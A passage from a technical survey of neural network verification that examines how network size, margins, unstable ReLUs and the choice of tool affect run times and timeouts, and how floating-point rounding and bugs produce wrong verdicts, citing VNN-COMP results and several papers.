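| 10 labels, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 10 labels, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| 200 labels, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
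| 200 labels, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 and left them unchanged at 8/255. The networks for 8/255 mislabel many images, which makes verification look easier because a mislabelled image is its own counterexample. The pattern remains when we count only the images that each network labels correctly, with timeouts rising from 7.9% to 16.8% at 2/255 and staying at 2.3% at 8/255.

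The training method is a plausible explanation. All six networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which adds two measures of error, one from attacked images and one from the bounds that interval arithmetic gives for the whole box. A network can lower the interval error by keeping its intervals narrow, which favours small weights and stable ReLUs. In the first layer, the intervals for a given set of weights are four times as wide at 8/255 as at 2/255, so the interval error penalises them more.

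A wider network trained at 8/255 may gain few unstable ReLUs, while training at 2/255 restricts them less. The low accuracy at 8/255 is consistent with this explanation. Counting the unstable ReLUs in the six networks would test it directly.

The timeouts also leave it unclear whether widening increased or reduced robustness. At 2/255 the share proved robust fell by almost six percentage points, but the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. If all the runs that timed out would eventually have ended in a proof, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

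With 10,000 images per network, the difference between 658 and 1,433 timeouts is not due to the choice of images. It could partly be due to the training run, because each row describes a single trained network, and training the same architecture again from a different random start could give a different count.

### Lattice networks on a fixed square

Training makes it hard to change a network's size without changing other things. James Ferlez's benchmark, one of the VNN-COMP 2026 sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, avoids this by using randomly generated two-level lattice networks, which combine affine functions in groups. Every network has two inputs, and the input region is always the square where both lie between −2 and 2. Only the network's size changes, from 8 affine functions and 8 groups to 64 of each.

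The number of weights grows much faster, from about 17,000 to 67 million, which is close to a factor of 8⁴ (4,096). It grows this fast because the benchmark stores each lattice as an ordinary fully connected network. The width of the layers grows with the number of functions times the number of groups, and a weight matrix grows with the square of the width. Most of the weights are zero, but a tool that multiplies full matrices still has to process them.

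The number of linear regions grows by a similar factor. With eight affine functions, 28 lines cut the square into at most 407 pieces. With 64 functions, 2,016 lines cut it into at most 2,033,137 pieces.

Each property requires the output to stay on one side of a randomly chosen number. The competition used 32 of these networks, with one instance for each and an average time limit of about ten minutes. The property holds in 20 instances and fails in 12.

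| Tool | Proved to hold, of 20 | Found violated, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT | 20 | 12 |
| CORA, Bright | 19 | 12 |
| ACT | 13 | 7 |
| NNV | 8 | 12 |
| nnenum | 3 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 12 |

Four tools decided every property, so proofs were still possible even with 67 million weights. Among the weaker tools, NNV and n2v found every violation but proved fewer than half of the true properties, and nnenum had almost as large a gap between the two.

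This makes sense for a square region. Testing one input takes a single pass through the network, and the number of inputs a tool must test depends on how much of the square violates the property. A larger network makes each pass slower but need not make the violating part smaller. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, returned the right verdict on all 32 instances, although its 20 "holds" answers are not proofs. A proof has to cover every piece of the square, and the largest networks can divide it into 5,000 times as many pieces as the smallest. An average over both verdicts would obscure this difference and would also depend on how many of the random properties were violated.

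### The same function in a larger network

Trained networks of different sizes are also hard to compare because they compute different functions, so their margins differ and the inputs that violate the property may differ too. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, removes this problem. Ladner and colleagues describe it as turning a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify by making stable ReLUs unstable. The region and the property stay the same.

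A simple identity shows how such a rewriting can work. For any number t, ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) equals z − t, because one of the two terms is always zero. So

ReLU(z) = ReLU(t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z))

for every z. The right-hand side uses three ReLUs instead of one. If t lies strictly between the limits l and u of z, the two inner ReLUs are unstable, even if the original ReLU was stable.

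Both ReLUs in the small network g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) are active on the box with x1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2, so the first bound gives the exact margin of 0.2. Rewriting both ReLUs with t = 0.65 produces four inner ReLUs. Their inputs all range from −0.35 to 0.35, so all four are unstable. Their triangle relaxations lower the bound to 0, which does not prove the property.

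The verifier has to split the problem in two by fixing the state of one inner ReLU. The linear-program bounds for the two halves are 0.025 and 0.175, which completes the proof. The proof takes three nodes instead of one, although the function and its margin are the same.

Setting t = 0 in the identity provides a control. The rewritten network again has six ReLUs, but z − t stays positive on this box and t − z stays negative, so every ReLU is stable. The first bound is again 0.2, and one node is enough. The two rewritten networks are the same size and compute the same function, so the extra nodes for t = 0.65 come only from the unstable ReLUs. A similar pair of rewritings would separate the two effects of size in a large network.

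In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances of the ReluSplitter benchmark. Seven tools found all 24 violations, as one would expect, since rewriting a network doesn't remove its counterexamples. The 96 true properties were harder. PyRAT proved 70 of them, Bright proved 58, and SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 28.

These totals mix original and rewritten networks, so they do not measure the effect of the rewriting. Measuring that effect would require comparing the times for each original network and its rewritten version under the same cutoff, but the competition allowed the rewritten networks three times as long.

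ReluSplitter can show that unstable ReLUs cause longer runs, but not how many of them an ordinary network gains as it grows, because it is designed to make verification harder. A verification tool could also undo ReluSplitter's changes to the network before starting verification, and the larger network would then take hardly any longer.

### What a fitted growth curve can support

Researchers often fit a curve to run time against network size, and the five digit classifiers show that such a curve can be unreliable. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fitted to their ReLU counts and average times explains 0.3% of the variation in time. On this line, a network ten times as large takes 15% longer to verify. Leaving out the 500-ReLU network changes that estimate to 3.4 times as long.

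The number of unstable ReLUs gives a much better fit, explaining 74% of the variation, and the time grows roughly with its square. But the line predicts far too long a time for another network in the same paper, a classifier of colour photographs with 107,496 ReLUs. On average, 1,906 of them were unstable at its training radius of 8/255, for which the line predicts about 41 minutes per image. Tjeng and colleagues measured 15 seconds. The network mislabels 73% of the photographs before any change, and the limits rule out about seven of the nine rival labels, so many of its instances may be easy for reasons unrelated to the count.

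Measurements at a few network sizes also cannot establish how run time grows. Suppose that verification takes 10 seconds with 100 ReLUs and 40 seconds with 200. These measurements fit exactly whether time grows with the square of the number of ReLUs or doubles with every 50 ReLUs added, but 1,000 ReLUs would take about 17 minutes in the first case and about 30 days in the second.

Fast results at small sizes do not contradict the exponential worst case either. Another VNN-COMP benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks with up to 700 hidden ReLUs, using constructions like those in the hardness proofs. In the results from Ladner and colleagues, four tools settled all 100 instances. On the last 30 instances listed, Vibecheck took about one second per violated property and three to eight seconds per property that holds. Any curve fitted to such times would suggest mild growth, even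 though verifying this family of networks is NP-hard.

How run time grows depends on the tool as well as the networks. On the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi and 36 seconds with the open-source solver GLPK, which also timed out on almost 4% of the images. Tools also change from year to year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a statement by the developers of α,β-CROWN that a new component can cut run time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable.

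A curve of run time against network size is most useful for predicting the average time for another network of a size between those tested, with the same training method, data, radius, tool and cutoff. Even that prediction requires several training runs at each size, because with only one, the effect of size can't be separated from random variation between runs. It would also help to plot separate curves for properties that hold and properties that are violated, and to report the number of unstable ReLUs alongside the times. Extending the curve beyond the largest network tested involves guessing how training will shape a larger network.

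## Why do regions of the same size take such different times?

Run times can differ greatly even when the network, radius and tool are the same. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on 500 colour photographs with one small classifier, a radius of 0.012 and a ten-minute cutoff. The tool settled about 180 instances within ten seconds and only 11 to 15 more before the cutoff, while 307 timed out.

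Time per node varies little between regions of one network, so the slow runs must have visited far more nodes. The small network is enough to show why boxes of the same size can need different numbers of nodes.

### Four boxes of radius 0.4

The network is again g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which equals 1 − max(|x1|, |x2|), and the property is g(x) > 0. The error in the table is the margin minus the bound at the root.

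| Centre of the box | Unstable ReLUs | Margin | Bound at the root | Error | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 5 |
| (0.7, 0) | 2 | −0.1 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

Around the origin, the bound is 1 − 2r = 0.2, which proves the property at once.

Around (0.4, 0.4), both coordinates run from 0 to 0.8. Their sum is never negative, so the first ReLU is active and g(x) = 1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The second ReLU's input ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, and its triangle gives

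g(x) ≥ 1 − x2 − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 0.4] = 0.6 − (x1 + x2)/2

The right-hand side falls to −0.2 at the corner (0.8, 0.8). Splitting on the second ReLU leaves g = 1 − x1 in one half and g = 1 − x2 in the other. Both are at least 0.2, so the proof takes three nodes.

Around (0.5, 0), both ReLU inputs range from −0.3 to 1.3. The slanted side of each triangle is y ≤ 0.8125 · z + 0.24375, and the bound becomes

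g(x) ≥ 0.5125 − 0.625 · x1

The bound is −0.05 at x1 = 0.9, so the search splits on the first ReLU. The inactive half has a bound of 0.45 and needs no further splitting. The active half still has a bound of −0.05, at the corner (0.9, 0.4), so the search splits it again. The two resulting cases have bounds of 0.1 and 0.6, so the search ends after five nodes.

Around (0.7, 0), x1 can reach 1.1, so the attack finds a counterexample and the run ends before the search begins.

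No single column explains the node counts. The first two boxes have the same error, and the first has more unstable ReLUs, but its margin is at least as large as the error. Of the three boxes where the property holds, the third has the smallest error but needs the most nodes, because its margin is smaller than the error and it has two ReLUs to split. A small margin doesn't require extra nodes when the relaxation is exact. On the box of radius 0.2 around (0.75, 0), the margin is only 0.05, but one node is enough because both ReLUs are active.

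In larger networks, all these quantities change together from one region to the next, so it is hard to tell which of them slows a run. ReluSplitter avoids this problem by adding unstable ReLUs without changing the margin. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) reports that this made verification more than five times slower on average for MNIST_fc, a set of fully connected digit classifiers. On two sets of image networks, some instances that had taken less than two minutes were still unsolved after twenty.

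### How close each input is to its threshold

A fixed radius can be far below the threshold of one input and above that of another. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* calls these thresholds critical ε values and uses their distribution over many inputs to describe how robust a network is. In the small network, the thresholds of the four centres are 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A radius of 0.4 is therefore 40%, 67%, 80% and 133% of the threshold, and the boxes need 1, 3, 5 and 0 nodes respectively. The node count rises and then suddenly drops, as it does when a single box grows.

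Run times can differ widely even when each radius is set to roughly the same fraction of its input's threshold. In one of the test sets used by Kaulen and colleagues, a program searches for the smallest radius, up to a limit of 0.005, at which an attack on each photograph succeeds, and the instance uses 70% of that radius. α,β-CROWN settled 198 of the 500 instances, in about 26 seconds on average, and timed out on the other 302. The attack only gives an upper estimate of the threshold, so some of these boxes may lie closer to a violation than others, but a spread from seconds to more than ten minutes probably has other causes too.

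### The same box with a different property

The margin depends on the property as well as the region. On the third box above, proving g(x) > 0 takes five nodes, but proving g(x) > −0.1 takes one, because the bound of −0.05 is already high enough. The property g(x) > 0.2 fails there, and an attack soon finds a counterexample.

For example, the first two properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks have the same input box. In it, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Property 2 requires that this score is never the highest of the five, because the highest score marks the worst choice.

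Proving a property can take longer than finding a violation, because a proof has to close every branch, while a search can stop at the first counterexample. In 2017, Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks and found violations in 35, after an average of 39 minutes. The maximum depth of the search was similar, averaging 47 nested splits for the proofs and 44 for the violations, but a proof took about 37,000 splits in total and a violation about 8,000. PyRAT now needs less than three seconds for each network on property 1, but the reason for the difference still applies.

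For a classifier, the property also determines how many rival labels the verifier has to exclude. The 500 photographs at the start of this section had only one rival each, the next label in a fixed list. The usual robustness property for ten labels has nine rivals. Its margin is the smallest of the nine margins, so adding rivals can lower it but never raise it. The first bounds may exclude most rivals immediately, as they did for some of the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues tested, and only the remaining ones need a search. Two boxes of equal size can therefore require different numbers of searches, since a photograph of a cat may have only "dog" left to exclude while a blurred photograph may have six labels left.

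### Five measurements of difficulty

Node counts are known only after a run. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, by David Troxell and colleagues, proposes a Difficulty Profile of five numbers that can be computed without running a verifier. Four of them each use the gradient of g, the value of g at sampled inputs, or the limits from interval arithmetic. The fifth combines the sampled values with the interval limits.

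- The minimum margin, M, is the lowest value of g among the sampled inputs. The true margin may be lower, because sampling can miss the worst input.
- The relative gap, G, is (M − L) / |M|, where L is the lower limit on g from interval arithmetic. It compares the looseness of a crude bound with the margin to be proved. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
- The unstable fraction, U, is the share of ReLUs that interval arithmetic leaves unstable.
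- Local-region complexity, A, estimates how many different affine pieces the box contains. At each sampled input, one computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of g in each input coordinate. After scaling and rounding the gradients, one counts how many are different and takes the logarithm.
- The effective gradient dimension, d, measures how many input coordinates matter. If the slopes are w1, w2 and so on, it is (|w1| + |w2| + …)² / (w1² + w2² + …), averaged over the samples. A gradient spread evenly over k coordinates gives k.

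The four small boxes show how these numbers behave. With enough samples, M is practically equal to the margin.

| Centre | M | G | U | Different gradients | d | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 100% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 8 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | 16 | 100% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.7, 0) | −0.1 | 16 | 100% | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Interval arithmetic loses exactly 1.6 on every box, so G rises here only because the margin shrinks. Sorting by either M or G puts the three boxes where the property holds in the right order of difficulty. The number of different gradients is highest for the easiest box. The value of d is the same for all of them because g always depends on one coordinate at a time. The last two boxes have the same G, but M is negative in the last one, which means sampling has already found a counterexample.

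### What the profile shows about timeouts

Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for 345 instances and ran five verifiers on them: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They built 225 of the instances so that the property would hold. The other 120 come from two existing benchmarks, 90 from MNIST_fc and 30 from oval21, which uses convolutional image classifiers. The time limit was 600 seconds for the new instances and 360 seconds for the others.

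Researchers can vary one kind of difficulty at a time by building instances around a known answer. In one family, the ReLUs come in pairs whose inputs add up to a fixed positive number. The two inputs can't both be negative, so at least one ReLU in each pair is always active. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately, so its bounds allow both to output zero. Enlarging these instances raises G, U and d together.

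In a second family, each rival label's score is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights. This sum is convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove the property. The sampled gradients show almost nothing unusual, with A at zero and d close to zero. The verifiers still slowed down or timed out as G grew, because they bound each ReLU separately and do not use the sum's convexity.

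Networks in a third family begin with layers that output the same values for every input in the box. The outputs of all later layers are then also constant over the box, so these networks can be very deep and still be easy to verify. The four tools that could read the networks settled all five instances, including one with 50 layers after the constant part.

For 203 of the 225 instances, the verdict follows from a mathematical construction or from an exact calculation of the threshold radius. The evidence is weaker for the other 22, which use polynomial networks. A program searched each box from 50 random starting points for a place where the label changes and found none, but such a place could still exist.

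On the existing benchmarks, different components were unusually high for different groups of instances. The last 16 MNIST_fc instances have values of G above 200,000, far higher than the rest, which suggests that loose bounds are the main obstacle. In oval21, seven consecutive instances that at most two of the five tools could prove have values of d above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. The likely obstacle for these instances is that g depends on so many pixels.

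A large d matters for a box because every coordinate can move by ε at once. To a first approximation, g can fall by ε · (|w1| + |w2| + …), where w is the gradient of g. If the gradient keeps the same Euclidean length and is spread evenly over the coordinates, this fall grows with the square root of d. With 1,000 pixels, the fall is about 32 times as large as it would be if the gradient were concentrated on one pixel.

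The components also interact. Troxell and colleagues grouped the runs by U and d and found that the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate where d was small, possibly because many unstable ReLUs depend on the same few input coordinates, so a few splits settle most of them. When g depends on hundreds of coordinates, fixing one ReLU leaves the others almost as uncertain as before. This would help explain why the number of unstable ReLUs alone predicts run time unreliably.

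Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the profile contains everything that affects run time, and they repeated few of the runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. They also tried and dropped 22 other candidate components, often because these were only weakly related to run time or timeouts. Components chosen this way tend to fit the runs used to choose them better than they fit new ones, so the results call for some caution. The comparison also pools very different families of networks, so a component can look predictive because it identifies a hard family, even if it can't distinguish hard regions from easy ones in the same network, which is what a user with one network and many regions needs.

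### Easy for one tool and hard for another

Difficulty also depends on the method. Branch and bound needs 1, 3 and 5 nodes for the three small boxes where the property holds. Pure path enumeration, which follows every combination of ReLU states that occurs, ends with 4, 2 and 3 sets. The box around the origin is the easiest of the three for branch and bound because it has a comfortable margin, but the hardest for path enumeration because it contains all four linear regions.

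Real tools differ in the same way. The table shows how many instances each tool settled correctly in the experiment by Troxell and colleagues. A dash means the tool could not read the networks.

| Family | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired ReLUs, never both inactive | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Radius set from the exact threshold | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
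| Convex rival scores | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 | 38 | 35 | 47 | 37 |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 3 |

PyRAT did best on MNIST_fc but settled fewer than half as many oval21 instances as Marabou. α,β-CROWN settled 193 of the 225 new instances, more than any other tool. Using the best tool for each family, chosen in hindsight, would have settled 202. On all 345 instances, the same approach would have raised the total from 249 to 269.

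These counts come from a server without a GPU, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, so they are a poor guide to which tool is best overall. They still show that a timeout in one tool is weak evidence that the instance is hard for every tool.

König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on 79 networks and found that none was best on every instance. The tools complemented one another, so a portfolio could do better than any single tool. If a user runs two tools side by side and takes the first answer, the run time for each region is the shorter of the two. This helps most when the tools are slow on different regions, but it requires twice the hardware and doesn't help when both tools time out.

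### Predicting which runs will time out

A user who could recognise early that a run will not finish in time could stop it and spend the time on other regions. Kaulen and colleagues trained a program to do this for α,β-CROWN and two other branch-and-bound verifiers, VeriNet and Oval. They used eleven sets of instances, each with one network and a cutoff of 600 seconds, though VeriNet and Oval could handle only some of them.

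Every ten seconds, the program receives a description of the run. Some of its features stay fixed after the start:

- the difference between the two highest scores on the unchanged image
- the first bounds on the margin
- the lowest margin that the attack reached
- the number of unstable ReLUs

Some of the measurements change as the search proceeds, including the current bounds, the number of branches, the share of branches closed, the depth of the search tree and the time taken by the latest batch of work. A random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, then estimates how likely the run is to time out. If this estimate exceeds a chosen level, the program stops the run and returns "unknown".

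With the level set at 99%, the program recognised 84% of the timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished, counting only runs that lasted longer than ten seconds. Its accuracy for α,β-CROWN was at least 97% on nine of the eleven sets. Its lowest accuracy was 47%, on a convolutional digit classifier, because so few runs timed out that the forest had hardly any examples to learn from.

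Averaged over all the sets and tools, early stopping cut the total run time by 64%. Adding up the results for α,β-CROWN shows what different levels cost:

| Required confidence | GPU hours | Verdicts reached |
|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 325.8 | 5,785 |
| 99% | 71.4 | 5,768 |
| 90% | 48.9 | 5,744 |
| 50% | 35.1 | 5,625 |

At the 99% level, the user loses 17 verdicts and saves more than three quarters of the time. The loss looks small partly because most verdicts arrive within ten seconds, before the program can stop anything. The loss can be serious among slower runs. For VeriNet on the 500 photographs with radius 0.012, the program wrongly stopped about half of the runs that would have finished after the first ten seconds. The verdicts lost to early stopping are therefore mainly slow ones, which someone studying difficult regions would most want to keep.

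A user with a new network would also save somewhat less time than reported. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the early stops on runs they had already recorded. They trained each forest on four fifths of a set and tested it on the rest, so the training data always included full-length runs of the same tool on the same network. The reported savings don't include the time needed to collect those training runs, which could cancel most of the gain for a few hundred regions but would matter little for many thousands.

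The most useful features differed between tools but were generally those describing the search tree. The first bounds mattered mainly at the early checkpoints, and the number of unstable ReLUs mattered little. Kaulen and colleagues suggest this is because that number limits the depth of the complete tree, which no run had time to explore. Another likely reason is that each forest covered a single network, and the number probably varies less between regions of one network than between differently trained networks, where it was a much better predictor.

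Run time proved harder to predict than timeouts. Kaulen and colleagues predicted it once per run, after the first ten seconds. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For α,β-CROWN on two fully connected digit classifiers, R² was 0.88 and 0.87. On the photographs with radius 0.012 it was −0.13, and on the convolutional digit classifier with few timeouts it was −8.10. In the last two cases, hardly any runs finished between ten seconds and the cutoff, so the forest had few intermediate times to train on. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that such predictions do not yet generalise well enough to be useful.

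## Can a finished run give a wrong verdict?

Rounding errors or bugs can make a finished run give a wrong verdict. The proof that a method is sound and complete assumes exact real numbers, but the program rounds most of its results. When the verdict is wrong, the recorded time doesn't measure how long it takes to settle the instance.

### Where rounding comes in

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant binary digits. A 32-bit number keeps 24 of these digits, or about seven decimal digits. Neural networks often run in this format, and so do some verifiers. For example, α,β-CROWN uses either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, according to its developers in Ladner and colleagues. Rounding can produce a bound slightly above zero when the exact value is slightly below, and the verifier then closes a branch that it should have split.

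Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs also accept solutions that break a constraint by a very small amount, called the tolerance. In the exact encoding of a ReLU, for example, the inequality y ≤ u · a keeps the output y at zero when a = 0. If the upper limit u is 100 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, an inactive ReLU can output up to 0.001. The solver may then report a counterexample that the network cannot produce.

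The deployed network rounds too, so even a flawless verifier may prove a property of the exact formula that the running program lacks.

### A margin smaller than the rounding error

The network g(x) = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has a margin of 1 − r on the box of radius r around the origin. Let r = 1 − h, where h = 2^−24 (about 0.00000006), which makes r the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. The margin is then h, so the property g(x) > 0 holds.

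Now run the network in 32-bit arithmetic at x1 = 1 − h and x2 = 4h, a point inside the box. The first ReLU's input is 1 + 3h. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2h apart, so this value lies exactly halfway between 1 + 2h and 1 + 4h, and the standard rule for ties picks 1 + 4h. The second ReLU's input, 1 − 5h, needs no rounding. The output depends on the order in which the program combines the four terms:

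| Order | After two terms | After three terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, first ReLU, second ReLU, 1 | −5h | −1 | 0 |
| 1, x1, first ReLU, second ReLU | 2 | 1 − 4h | h |

With the first order, the output is zero, which violates the property. With the second, the computer also rounds 1 + x1 up to 2, and the two errors cancel. A verdict of "holds" is therefore right for the formula but wrong for the program that implements it using the first order.

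### Violations in verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed the same thing can happen in trained image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, on one network for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. They dimmed 32 images from each data set until the verifier could only just prove the property. They then ran five implementations of each network on CPUs and GPUs, and searched each box for an input that the running network mislabelled.

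Jia and Rinard found violations in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 occurred with the Winograd method, which computes convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors. Jia and Rinard chose boxes with a margin close to zero, so the overall rate of 26% doesn't apply to ordinary images.

CROWN, used as an incomplete verifier, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones. Because its bounds are loose, it rarely proves a property by a tiny margin, which gives it some protection against rounding errors. A complete verifier has less of this protection because it also has to decide the cases with tiny margins.

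Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested less extreme instances in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated networks from two VNN-COMP benchmarks into C code and retried the recorded counterexamples. Of the 208 properties recorded as violated, 206 were still violated. For the other two, none of the eleven recorded counterexamples worked. Rounding could explain this, but the competition accepted counterexamples within a tolerance at the time, so some may never have been exact violations.

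### Wrong verdicts from current tools

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell and colleagues built 225 instances in which the property should hold, so they could count wrong verdicts directly. Eight of 773 verdicts were wrong. Marabou returned "violated" five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT never did.

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. Several tools reported a violation when the radius was 0.999 times the "exact" threshold, a gap of only 0.0001 for a threshold of 0.1. That threshold comes from a mixed-integer solver, so the ground-truth label becomes less certain as the gap shrinks towards the solver's tolerance.

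They also found a bug that produced false "holds" verdicts. With several rival labels, a verifier should return "violated" if any of them can win, and "holds" only if it has ruled out all of them. A preliminary step in one tool appeared to return the result for the last rival alone. If "dog" could beat "cat" but the last label on the list could not, the tool could return "holds". The developers have since fixed the bug. The paper does not name the tool because it was under anonymous review.

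Such errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool had found a counterexample to contradict these results, which later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

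### How the competition checks counterexamples

In earlier editions of VNN-COMP, a counterexample could violate the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance and still count as valid, so two opposite verdicts could both be correct. For example, on the small network with r = 0.99995, the property holds with a margin of 0.00005. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1.00005, 0) would count as part of the box, and g is −0.00005 there, so the point would be a valid counterexample.

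For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and proves any "holds" verdict on that instance wrong. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input avoids the penalty for a wrong answer, but the result does not count against other tools. In the example, a tool that submitted (0.99995, 0) would avoid the penalty, even though its verdict is wrong.

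A tool can also lose points for a correct "violated" verdict if its counterexample is missing or invalid. The competition's count of incorrect results can therefore include correct verdicts, so it is a poor measure of how often tools are unsound. It also misses a false "holds" verdict if no tool finds a valid counterexample. The reference program also rounds, so its result for inputs very close to the boundary could change with another version or processor.

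### Checking a proof of "holds"

If a counterexample fails its check, the verifier can't conclude that the property holds. It has to continue the search or return "unknown".

A verifier can make a "holds" verdict checkable by saving its search tree with a short calculation for each final node. For the small network with r = 0.6, the tree has four final nodes. At the node where both ReLUs are active, g(x) = 1 − x1, so x1 ≤ 0.6 gives g(x) ≥ 0.4. A separate program can repeat the four calculations in exact fractions and confirm that the tree covers both states of every ReLU it splits. This checker needs no attack, branching rule or optimisation, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to trust.

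A larger search produces a longer proof, which takes more storage and more time to check. β-CROWN averaged 510,000 branches on one of the networks described earlier, and a tree of that size would leave hundreds of thousands of calculations to store and check. The proof also covers only the network computed in exact arithmetic, not a program that rounds. Zhou and colleagues cite proof-producing verifiers by Isac and colleagues from 2022, but note that these depend on one particular base verifier and cannot test most other tools.

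ACT, a VNN-COMP entrant, uses a check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values with the bounds that the verifier has computed. Any value outside its bounds shows that the verifier made an error, but finding no such values doesn't prove that the bounds are correct.

### Safer arithmetic

With directed rounding, the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the exact value stays between them. At the input in the 32-bit example, this puts the first ReLU's output between 1 + 2h and 1 + 4h. Adding the terms in the first order then puts g between 0 and 2h. These limits are correct but include zero, so the verifier can't prove the property. Directed rounding therefore restores soundness but loses completeness in the narrowest cases. For the proof to cover the deployed program, the limits must also allow for that program's rounding,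 and Jia and Rinard warn that changing to a faster convolution method or a shorter number format could invalidate the proof.

Using exact fractions throughout would avoid the verifier's rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard doubt that this would be fast enough. The initial bounds on every ReLU would also have to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which common software doesn't offer.

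Jia and Rinard point out that leaving a safety buffer, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, does not guarantee a correct verdict. The size of the error depends on the network; for instance, multiplying all the scores by ten million also multiplies the rounding errors.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256, and rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple removes any error smaller than 1/512. Binarized networks are the extreme case, using only two values. But the user has to train a different network, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied such networks much less.

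### Checking the program itself

A software verifier analyses the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time.

| Tool | Right | Wrong "violated" | Wrong "holds" |
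|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 1,018 verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. This rate does not apply to ReLU network verifiers, which are different tools. Of the 225 errors, 139 came from programs that test a single mathematical or activation function, such as an exponential.

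Modelling rounding exactly also takes far more time. The benchmark includes 96 networks that encode Boolean formulas, and ESBMC settled only 16 of them, none with more than eight variables. Four network verifiers settled every instance of the similar VNN-COMP benchmark, but they did not model the deployed program's rounding.

### Benchmarks with known answers

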